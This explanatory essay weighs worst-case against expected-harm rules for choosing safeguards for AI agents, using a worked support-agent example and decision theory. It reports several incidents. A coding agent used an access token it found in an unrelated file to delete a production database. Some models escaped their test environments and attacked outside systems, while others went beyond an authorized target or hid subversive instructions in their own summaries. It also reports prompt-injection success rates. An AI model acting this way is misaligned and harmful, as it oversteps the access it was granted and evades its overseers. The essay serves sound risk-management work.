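# Worst-case harm or expected harm: how to prioritize safeguards for AI agents

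## How do the two ways of ranking safeguards differ?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over several steps with limited human direction. Companies run agents that answer customers, pay invoices, update databases and write software. Such an agent can do damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it, so the company that runs it (its operator) uses safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely, smaller or easier to undo. Examples include backups, spending limits, filters on outgoing messages, human approval of large payments and withholding a password from the agent. Few operators can afford every safeguard at once, so they need a rule for choosing which to put in place first.

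An operator can rank safeguards by the worst harm they prevent, however unlikely, or by the expected harm they prevent, which weights each harm by its likelihood. The two rankings are often the same. When they differ, the operator is usually choosing between preventing a frequent, minor harm and preventing a disaster that may never happen.

Several large and mid-sized US banks were weighing this choice in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Earlier that year, experimental OpenAI models had escaped their testing safeguards and gotten into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. The banks responded by moving credentials and critical systems out of their agents' reach and limiting how long an agent may run.

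### Likelihood, severity and reach

Likelihood is the probability that a given harm occurs in a stated period, such as a year, or in a stated number of tasks. Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs. An agent's expected harm is the sum, over all the harms it might cause, of likelihood times severity:

expected harm = (likelihood₁ × severity₁) + (likelihood₂ × severity₂) + …

Expected harm is the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000. The worst case is the most severe harm that the agent's access and abilities allow, however unlikely.

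The severity of the worst case depends on an agent's blast radius, which is everything the agent can reach and damage if it fails or is hijacked. Giving an agent an administrator's password instead of access to one customer's record enlarges its blast radius, even if the model is the same. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends isolating agents from other systems to limit their blast radius. Whichever rule an operator follows, it compares the risk that would remain with a safeguard in place, called the residual risk, to the risk without that safeguard.

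The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact (its word for severity) and lists factors that raise each. Write access, sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse raise the impact. Autonomy and complicated tasks raise the likelihood. Access to outside systems raises both, because a connection that lets data leak out can also let in prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which it may follow as if they came from its user.

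### A worked example

A hypothetical company uses an agent for customer support. The agent can look up accounts, issue refunds and change the production database, the live database the business runs on. Each year, it issues 2,000 wrong refunds of $50, which cost $100,000 in total. It also has a 2% chance of leaking customer data, which would cost $3 million, so the expected harm from a leak is $60,000. Finally, it has a 0.1% chance of destroying the production database, which would cost $40 million, so the expected harm is $40,000. The total expected harm is $200,000 a year, and the worst-case harm is $40 million.

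The company can choose among three safeguards. Each costs $30,000 for the year, including the value of any useful work the agent can no longer do.

| Safeguard | Effect | Expected harm removed in a year | Worst case if the company buys only this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halves the number of wrong refunds | $50,000 | $40 million |
| B | Halves the likelihood of a data leak | $30,000 | $40 million |
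| C | Removes the agent's permission to delete data | $40,000 | $3 million |

Ranking by expected harm gives the order A, C, B. Since the costs are equal, this is also the order of harm removed per dollar, with $1.67 for A, $1.33 for C and $1.00 for B. A company with $30,000 to spend buys A, and one with $60,000 buys A and C. A company with $90,000 could add B or skip it, since B saves exactly what it costs.

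Under the worst-case rule, C comes first because only C lowers the worst case. Once C is in place, the worst that can happen is a $3 million leak. The rule then gives no basis for choosing between A and B, because neither makes that leak smaller. A acts on refunds, and B halves the chance of a leak without changing its cost.

A and B tie because a strict worst-case rule gives no value to any safeguard that only lowers likelihood. Suppose the company could replace B with a cap on the number of records the agent can open. The cap would leave the likelihood of a leak at 2% but halve its cost to $1.5 million, removing $30,000 of expected harm, the same as B. Once C is in place, however, the cap would also halve the worst-case harm, which B would leave unchanged. The likelihood of the worst case also doesn't matter under this rule. If the chance of destroying the database were one in a million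 a year, C would remove $40 of expected harm for $30,000 and would still rank first.

Ranking by expected harm avoids that absurdity but makes the order sensitive to small changes in the estimated probabilities. C overtakes A once the likelihood of destruction passes 0.125% a year, because 0.125% of $40 million is $50,000. Below 0.075%, C falls behind B. Changing the estimate from once in about 1,300 years to once in 800 years therefore moves C from last place to first. The company could never detect a difference that small in its own records, because at either rate the chance of getting through ten years without losing the database is about 99%. The refund figure is much more reliable, since the accounts show how many wrong refunds went out. The ranking therefore depends on the number that the company knows least about, and decision theorists disagree over how to act on such an uncertain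 probability.

### Ranking risks and ranking safeguards

Many risk assessments list risks by size, but that order doesn't show how much risk a dollar spent on each safeguard would remove. In the example, a data leak is the second-largest risk by expected harm, but the safeguard against it ranks last because it removes the least expected harm per dollar.

Environmental regulators faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The US Environmental Protection Agency developed comparative risk analysis to compare the hazards it regulates with the money and staff it spends on each. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* objects that ranking risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the most risk reduction from a budget. It plots how far three hypothetical risks fall as spending on each rises. The smallest risk has the steepest curve, so the next dollar should go to reducing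 it. The largest risk comes second and the middle one last.

Hammitt also pointed out that the order of risks depends on how the analyst sorts them into classes, and that no principle determines which classes are right. Air pollution may rank high as a single item, but when an analyst lists ozone, particulates and carbon monoxide separately, some of them rank low. The support agent's refunds are the largest risk when counted as one item, but divided equally among ten product lines they become ten risks of $10,000, each smaller than the loss of the database. The refund safeguard would remove $50,000 of risk under either grouping.

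To rank safeguards, an operator has to know how well each one works, what it costs and what new risks it brings. Hammitt conceded that this is far more information than a ranking of risks requires. Where the biggest risks are also the cheapest to reduce, ranking the risks is enough.

A risk matrix is a cruder shortcut that replaces probabilities and dollars with scores on a short scale. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* finds that when the least likely events are also the most severe, a matrix can invert the true order and do worse than picking at random. The support agent's harms fit this pattern. If likelihood and severity are each scored from 1 to 5 and then multiplied, refunds might get 5 × 1 = 5, a leak 2 × 4 = 8, and destruction of the database 1 × 5 = 5. The leak ranks first, and the refunds, which are the largest expected harm, tie with destruction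 of the database, which is the smallest.

An operator who buys safeguards in ranked order until the money runs out can choose poorly even if the ranking is sound. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) argued that this method falls short when the effects of the measures are uncertain and correlated, and recommended choosing a whole portfolio at once. For example, if two filters rely on the same detection software, an attack that slips past the software defeats both, so they protect less against a bad year than two independent filters would. The invented company can buy in ranked order only because each of its safeguards acts on a separate harm and the savings add up.

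### Why the choice matters more for agents than for chatbots

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the chatbots of a couple of years ago as simple question-and-answer machines. A chatbot can contribute to serious harm, but usually through a person who acts on its answer and has a chance to notice the mistake first. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an agent as a system that repeatedly plans, acts through its tools and observes the result. Its errors can therefore take effect without anyone reviewing them, as they often do. Reid and colleagues cite the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that models are often more likely to carry out harmful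 requests when they run as agents than when they run as chatbots.

The lack of anyone reading an agent's actions matters more when the agent works quickly. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data. According to the cloud provider Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token carried the widest access Railway offers, and the interface ran such deletions immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway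 later recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay so that customers can reverse a deletion.

A token limited to the test environment would have kept the live database out of reach, and the new delay makes a deletion easier to repair. A worst-case ranking favours safeguards like these, which limit the harm from an agent's wrong guess without making the guess less likely.

An agent's permissions determine how far such an error can spread. The Australian Signals Directorate says the level of risk an agent can introduce depends directly on its privileges, and gives the example of a support agent much like the invented one. The operator connects a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent to call sensitive account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing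 and refunds.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, combine these features in a formula based on the way banks estimate loan losses. The expected harm from one session of an agent's work is the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and its blast radius. Severity is lower when someone is more likely to notice the action in time and be able to repair it. In the support-agent example, the $3 million figure for severity already includes the blast radius, because it is the cost of everything a leak would expose.

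The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. With h at 0.4% and 12 steps, two of the illustrative values that Nagaraj and Lee use, the chance is 4.7%, and with 24 steps it is 9.2%. An agent that works twice as long before anyone checks it is nearly twice as likely to do something harmful, so the banks' limits on running time can be justified by expected harm as well as by worst-case harm.

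The three factors also tend to rise together. An attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from the people who might reverse them, and widen the agent's access. Multiplying the factors' separate averages therefore understates the expected harm. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-operations agent, again with illustrative numbers, and found that the product of the averages was $838 of financial loss per session, while the true average was $1,775. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. An operator can avoid this error by averaging severity over the cases where the harm happens, including attacks, but that requires data on attacks it may never have seen.

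All this widens the gap between an agent's ordinary failures and its worst one. The support agent's typical error costs $50 and its worst costs $40 million, 800,000 times as much, and a single tool call could cause either. The two rules tend to favour similar safeguards when the typical and worst harms are close in size, but with a gap this large they can favour spending the same $30,000 on quite different safeguards.

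Some operators already give more weight to worst-case harm. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, assessed an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. It did not score how likely a mistake was. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

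That caution means the agent does less work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms, noting that tighter containment limits both the damage from any single action and what the agent can accomplish. Estimating the likelihood of harm might have shown that some of the forbidden tenth of tasks were safe enough to automate. Dayos plans to reconsider those tasks as safeguards improve and evidence accumulates that they work in practice.

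## How often do AI agents cause harm, and how bad has it been?

The support company's 2% chance of a leak and 0.1% chance of losing its database are invented. A real operator would have to estimate these chances. There are no loss tables for AI agents like the ones insurers keep for cars and houses, so operators must rely on partial records: counts of what agents do in ordinary use, success rates of staged attacks, a few accidents, and lists of incidents and lawsuits. These records are fairly informative about everyday errors but much less so about disasters.

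### What agents do in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

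The 0.8% of actions classed as irreversible differ widely in severity. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but rarely does much damage. Permanently deleting a database would fall into the same category.

People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. Interrupting helps when an agent is partway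 through a long, misguided edit, but it would hardly have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm), then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Disguised code for stealing access keys averaged 6.0, though Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. Averaging hides the one call in a group that could do great damage, and Anthropic's plot leaves out groups with too few calls or customers. Omitting those groups is reasonable in a study of typical use, but it removes some of the rare actions that matter most to a worst-case estimate.

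The study classified what could go wrong but did not record what did, so none of these figures is a rate of harm. It also assessed each call separately, so it would miss a series of individually harmless calls that together wipe out a database. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. All the calls went to one developer's models between late 2025 and early 2026.

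### From one action to a year of actions

Even a very small error rate adds up over a year. Suppose the support agent makes a million tool calls a year, about 2,700 a day, and 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample. That makes 8,000 irreversible actions. If the agent gets each one right 99.99% of the time, it will make an average of 0.8 irreversible mistakes a year, and the chance of at least one is

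1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Most of those mistakes would be minor, such as misdirected emails. To keep the likelihood of destroying the database at 0.1% a year, as the example assumes, the agent would have to do so far more rarely, in no more than about one of every 8 million irreversible actions.

A test with a few thousand trials could not distinguish that rate from one in 80,000, because the agent would probably have no failures at either rate. But at one in 80,000, the chance of losing the database would be 9.5% a year, and the expected harm would be $3.8 million. Removing the agent's permission to delete data would then cost $30,000 and prevent more than 100 times that amount in expected harm.

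### How often staged attacks succeed

Agents also do harm when attackers mislead them. Developers do publish failure rates for this in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that they release with new models. OpenAI tests agents against what it calls indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in emails, web pages or files, and against direct ones, in which the user tries to override the agent's higher-priority instructions. Indirect injection is the greater worry for a support agent, because it reads messages from strangers all day.

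In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such weaknesses, and that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). In October, it reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the tests are comparable, the failure rate fell by about four-fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones.

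Anthropic's results depend heavily on the setting and the number of tries. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reported later figures, taken from the system card for Claude Fable 5, for tests where attackers could adapt their methods.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
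| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
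| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |

These numbers are not comparable across developers because the tests differ. Comparisons within one company are also difficult. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate in coding than the older Opus 4.6, which may reflect stronger attacks rather than a weaker model. Fable 5's rate is a fifth of Opus 4.8's, yet Anthropic described the two as broadly comparable across its tests of malicious attacks on agents. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

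The Opus 4.6 figures also show that operators can't calculate the effect of repeated attacks from the success rate of a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 40 attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The measured rate was 78.6%, even after 200 attempts. Presumably attacks succeeded almost immediately in some test scenarios and nearly always failed in others. An operator's own agent could resemble either kind of scenario, so the average may greatly overstate or understate its risk.

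A test can also miss a weakness. The security vendor PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but if it is right, an operator relying on any other known benchmark would have put that model's failure rate at zero.

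As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in actual use. To calculate that, an operator would also need to know how many attacks reach its agent and how many of the successful ones do harm. Suppose every successful injection leaks the support company's data and GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% applies. The company's 2% annual likelihood of a leak then corresponds to about 0.7 attacks a year. Seven attacks a year could raise the likelihood to as much as 20%. The company has no good way to predict how many attacks it will face, especially when attackers choose targets where they expect to succeed.

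### What the known accidents cost

The PocketOS accident is hard to use as an estimate of severity. The deletion could have permanently destroyed the business's records, but the cloud provider recovered the data, so the actual loss was some disruption and the work of recovery.

The support company faces the same uncertainty. The $40,000 expected harm from losing its database is based on every deletion being permanent and costing $40 million. If half of all deletions were recoverable, at a cost of $1 million each, the expected harm would drop to $20,500, and removing the agent's permission to delete data would become the least valuable of the three safeguards instead of the second most valuable. The worst case would still be $40 million. The company can't judge from one recovered database whether half is a reasonable guess, but it could by testing its own backups.

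Data leaks have a longer history, although most of it comes from ordinary breaches. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs an average of $5.89 million. Replacing the example's $3 million with that figure would raise the expected harm from a leak to $117,800 a year and move the safeguard that halves the likelihood of a leak from last place to first. But an average is a poor guide to the worst breach, and it can include only detected breaches.

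Cross also describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could use an indirect injection to extract data without the user doing anything. EchoLeak is good evidence that such a leak is possible, but a vulnerability causes no harm until someone exploits it.

### Agents that left their test environments

According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped controlled test environments that year and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction. Reuters found no reported damage. Insurers were already reviewing the wording of their cyber policies when the incidents occurred.

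Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

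Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. These figures don't apply to an ordinary customer's agent, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases. Giving models internet access was AISI's standard practice at the time, and AISI has since changed it. The runs are better evidence of what a capable model may do without those restrictions than of how often deployed agents misbehave.

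They also matter for estimating severity, because the people affected had nothing to do with the test. The support company's $40 million worst case covers only the loss of its own database. If its agent can reach the internet, a full estimate would also have to include damage to other people's systems, for which the company has no inventory or prices.

### What incident lists and lawsuits leave out

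The kind of loss record that insurers use is only beginning to form for AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. The companies that deploy AI, which buy the insurance and choose the safeguards, barely appear in the data so far.

Lists of public incidents tend to miss both the small, frequent losses of companies that deploy AI agents and the disasters those companies narrowly avoid, so they are weak evidence that deployers are safe. People who appear in deepfakes and authors whose work has been copied have reasons to complain publicly, and some of them can sue. But if a company's support agent mistakenly refunded a customer an extra $50, the customer wouldn't sue, and the company would have little reason to publicize the error. If an agent deleted a database and the company restored it from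 a backup overnight, outsiders might never hear about it.

We also can't calculate the likelihood of harm from the 713 incidents alone, because we would need to know how many systems were in use and how much they did. Anthropic's usage study counts nearly a million actions but not the harms that followed. Dividing the incidents by the actions would be meaningless, because the two counts cover different systems, periods and kinds of harm.

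Near misses could fill some of the gap, because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Some developers have begun to publish them. The software developer and blogger Willison notes that OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one, models in training had put subversive instructions in the summaries they write for themselves when they run short of working memory. Six reports chosen by the developer can alert operators to types of failure they had not considered, but can't show how common those failures are.

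### Models change before the records build up

Even with complete reporting, a single company would need many years of records to show that a disaster is rare. After n years without one, it can be 95% confident only that the annual likelihood is below about 3/n. To confirm that its chance of losing the database is no more than 0.1% a year, the support company would need 3,000 years without a loss, or one year without a loss at each of 3,000 similar companies.

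By then, most of the companies would be using a different model. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 followed ten weeks later. OpenAI moved at a similar pace, releasing a system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. If each model lasted ten weeks and the count had to restart with each new one, the pool would need about 15,600 companies.

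The rate can change greatly with a new model. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. An operator still relying on an estimate from the older model would have greatly overestimated the rate within weeks.

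Other comparisons of the same two models show a smaller improvement. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* cites a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator has no obvious way to tell whether this result or the larger improvement better predicts its own agent's behaviour. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning about its alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". For example, a model with no failures in 100 runs could still have a failure rate of 3%.

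Anthropic has also reported progress. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) writes that the new model was better at finding software vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests, less inclined to break out of its test environment. An agent with both changes might cause harm less often but be able to do more damage when it did, so estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm would need separate updates.

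Records of which permissions let a mistake become a disaster stay useful for longer than records of how often one model made mistakes, because the permissions don't depend on the model. For example, a different model with the token that PocketOS's agent found could also have deleted the database.

### Which input is better known

An operator can learn from its own accounts how often everyday errors happen and how much they cost. For rare disasters, the severity is better known than the likelihood. Before anything goes wrong, the support company can list what its agent can reach, estimate what each loss would cost and check whether its backups work. Its cost estimate may be off by a factor of two or more, as the gap between $3 million and $5.89 million for a leak suggests. But tests of how likely it is to lose the database can't distinguish between rates that differ by a factor of 100.

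This advantage depends on the list being complete. The company can estimate the cost of losing its own database much more easily than the cost of what an agent with internet access might do to someone else's.

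## What does decision theory advise when the probabilities are uncertain?

Suppose the support company's engineers can agree only that the chance of losing the database is between 0.01% and 1% a year. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The roll of a fair die is uncertain but not ambiguous, because the odds of each number are known.

It has $30,000 to spend, enough for the refund safeguard (A) or for removing the agent's permission to delete data (C). A prevents $50,000 of wrong refunds, so it nets $20,000 whatever the risk to the database. C prevents between $4,000 and $400,000 of expected harm, so it nets anything from a loss of $26,000 to a gain of $370,000. The company's total expected cost for the year, including refunds, leaks and the price of the safeguard, would be:

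| Chance of losing the database | With A | With C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $144,000 | $190,000 |
| 0.1% | $180,000 | $190,000 |
| 1% | $540,000 | $190,000 |

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. This principle, called dominance, doesn't settle the company's choice, because A is better below 0.125% and C is better above it. Theorists disagree about which principles to follow beyond dominance.

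### The main rules

Let L(a, s) be the loss if the company chooses option a and the world turns out to be in state s. The simplest version has two states: the agent destroys the database this year, or it doesn't.

The standard rule is to maximize expected utility, where utility measures how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. Expected utility is calculated like expected harm, but with utility in place of severity, so the two rules give the same ranking if each dollar lost is equally bad. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $40 million might consider that outcome as bad as losing $60 million it could survive. At a 0.1% chance, C would then be worth $60,000 a year and beat A. Expected utility therefore allows extra weight for disasters, as long as the weight reflects how bad they are.

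The statistician Wald proposed a rule that uses no probabilities. Minimax means finding the largest loss each option could lead to and choosing the option for which it is smallest:

choose a to minimize the maximum over s of L(a, s)

Theorists who count gains instead of losses call the same rule maximin. It is the strict worst-case rule under which C came first. It is most natural against an opponent who deliberately picks the worst state.

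Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing each loss to the smallest loss the company could have had in the same state. The difference is called regret:

regret(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss any option gives in state s

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. It can give a different answer from maximin, as in an example from *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021). The amounts in the example are gains.

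| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $10 | $2 | $2 | $20 |
| Y | $1 | $30 | $1 | $1 | $9 |
| Z | $4 | $18 | $7 | $4 | $12 |

Maximin favours Z, which guarantees at least $4. Minimax regret favours Y, because the costliest mistake is missing the $30.

The economist Hurwicz thought it too pessimistic to look only at the worst outcome. His rule takes a weighted average of the worst and the best:

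H(a) = α × (largest loss) + (1 − α) × (smallest loss)

The weight α is between 0 and 1, and the option with the lowest H wins. Setting α to 1 gives Wald's rule. If the company ignores leaks, which neither safeguard affects, C wins whenever α is above 0.125%. That is also the probability at which C overtakes A, because with only two outcomes α weights them just as a probability would. But α measures the company's pessimism, and no evidence about the agent could show that the company chose the wrong value.

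In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out the axioms behind maxmin expected utility, a rule for decisions where the probabilities are only partly known. The decision maker starts with a set of plausible probabilities, calculates each option's expected utility under each of them, and judges the option by the lowest result. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility if the set contains a single probability for each state, and the same as Wald's maximin rule if it contains every possible probability.

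### Applying them to the two safeguards

Savage's rule in its original form does not use the company's range of probabilities. If the agent destroys the database, the regret from choosing A is $39.95 million. If it doesn't, the regret from choosing C is $50,000. The rule therefore selects C, and would still select it if the chance of destruction were one in a million.

The company can work out the expected regret at each probability in the range and take the largest. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) calls this minimax expected regret. The gap between A and C changes linearly with the probability, so only the two ends of the range matter.

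| Safeguard | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 1% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| C | $46,000 | $0 | $46,000 |

Minimax regret again favours C. If the company buys C, it will be at most $46,000 a year worse off, on average, than if it had known the true probability. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends judging medical treatment rules this way, because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whatever the truth is.

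Maxmin expected utility agrees. The highest expected cost is $540,000 with A and $190,000 with C.

However, that result depends on comparing total costs. The company could instead compare net savings, which are what it would have paid with no safeguard ($164,000 at the low probability and $560,000 at the high one) minus the total cost. The worst result would then be a gain of $20,000 for A and a loss of $26,000 for C, so maxmin expected utility would favour A. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome doesn't change that rule's answer, but adding an amount that varies with the state or the probability can. Expected utility and minimax regret give the same answer in both cases. Total cost is the better basis here because the company has to pay the whole bill, and net savings leave out the loss of the database when A fails to prevent it.

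The company can't settle the choice by taking the middle of its range, because there is more than one way to calculate the middle. The average of 0.01% and 1% is 0.505%, at which C nets $172,000, far more than A. But 0.1% is also in the middle, since it is ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one, and at 0.1% C nets only $10,000, less than A. Someone who thinks in years might average once in 10,000 years and once in 100 years to get once in 5,050 years, at which C loses $22,000.

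A defender of expected utility would say that the company should weight each figure in the range by its plausibility and use the average. If the company spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it thinks the chance is as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, the average is about 0.215% and C nets $56,000. The average is well above 0.1% because the high figures exceed 0.1% by much more than the low ones fall short of it. If the company believed only the two end figures were possible, C would be the best option as long as the company gave the 1% figure more than about a 12% chance of being right.

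So a company can favour C without adopting any special rule for ambiguity. It would prefer A on expected cost only if it were quite confident that the risk is near the bottom of the range.

### Consistency and Ellsberg's urn

The main argument for expected utility is that it follows from a few plausible rules of consistency. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) describes two of them. The first is that a person can rank all the options without going in circles, so if C is better than A and A is better than B, then C is better than B. The second is Savage's sure-thing principle, that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on what happens in states where both give the same result. For example, the company might cancel the agent before it starts work, which would make A and C equally useless. The amount of money the company would lose by cancelling therefore shouldn't affect whether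 it prefers A or C.

Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy these rules and a few others acts as if maximizing expected utility with a definite probability for every event. The probabilities can be degrees of belief, which an observer could infer from the bets the person accepts, so they need not come from records of past events.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that break the sure-thing principle. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. People first choose between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

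People commonly choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they pick the bet with known odds, one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow". But no set of probabilities can justify both choices. Red is the better bet in the first case only if it is more likely than black. Yellow adds the same chance to both bets in the second case, so "red or yellow" would then have to be more likely than "black or yellow".

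Maxmin expected utility explains the pattern. The number of black balls could be anywhere from 0 to 60, so the lowest chance of winning is one in three for red and zero for black. In the second case, the lowest chance is one in three for "red or yellow" and two in three for "black or yellow".

Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but Hill notes that later experiments found the same tendency. Several of the people who broke the principle, including Savage, knew the theory well and still wanted to keep their choices after thinking it over. This is a difficulty for a theory justified by how reasonable its axioms seem on reflection. But Hill adds that with ten possible colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the urn whose contents they don't know.

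Ellsberg anticipated the objection that caution counts the worst possibilities twice, since a good estimate of the odds already includes them. He imagined a cautious person replying that the estimate rests on very little: "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies". He proposed a compromise that gives some weight to the best estimate and the rest to the worst plausible one:

value of a = ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest plausible expected value)

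Here ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose the support company's best estimate is 0.1%. A costs $10,000 less than C at that probability but $350,000 more at the top of the range, so the company would choose A only if ρ were above about 97%. Few operators could be that confident in an estimate for an event they have never seen.

Ellsberg acknowledged that the rule often favours familiar practices over new ones, even when the familiar practice is riskier, because people know its odds better. An operator who used the rule to decide whether to use an agent at all might keep a slow, error-prone manual process only because the operator had years of records on its errors.

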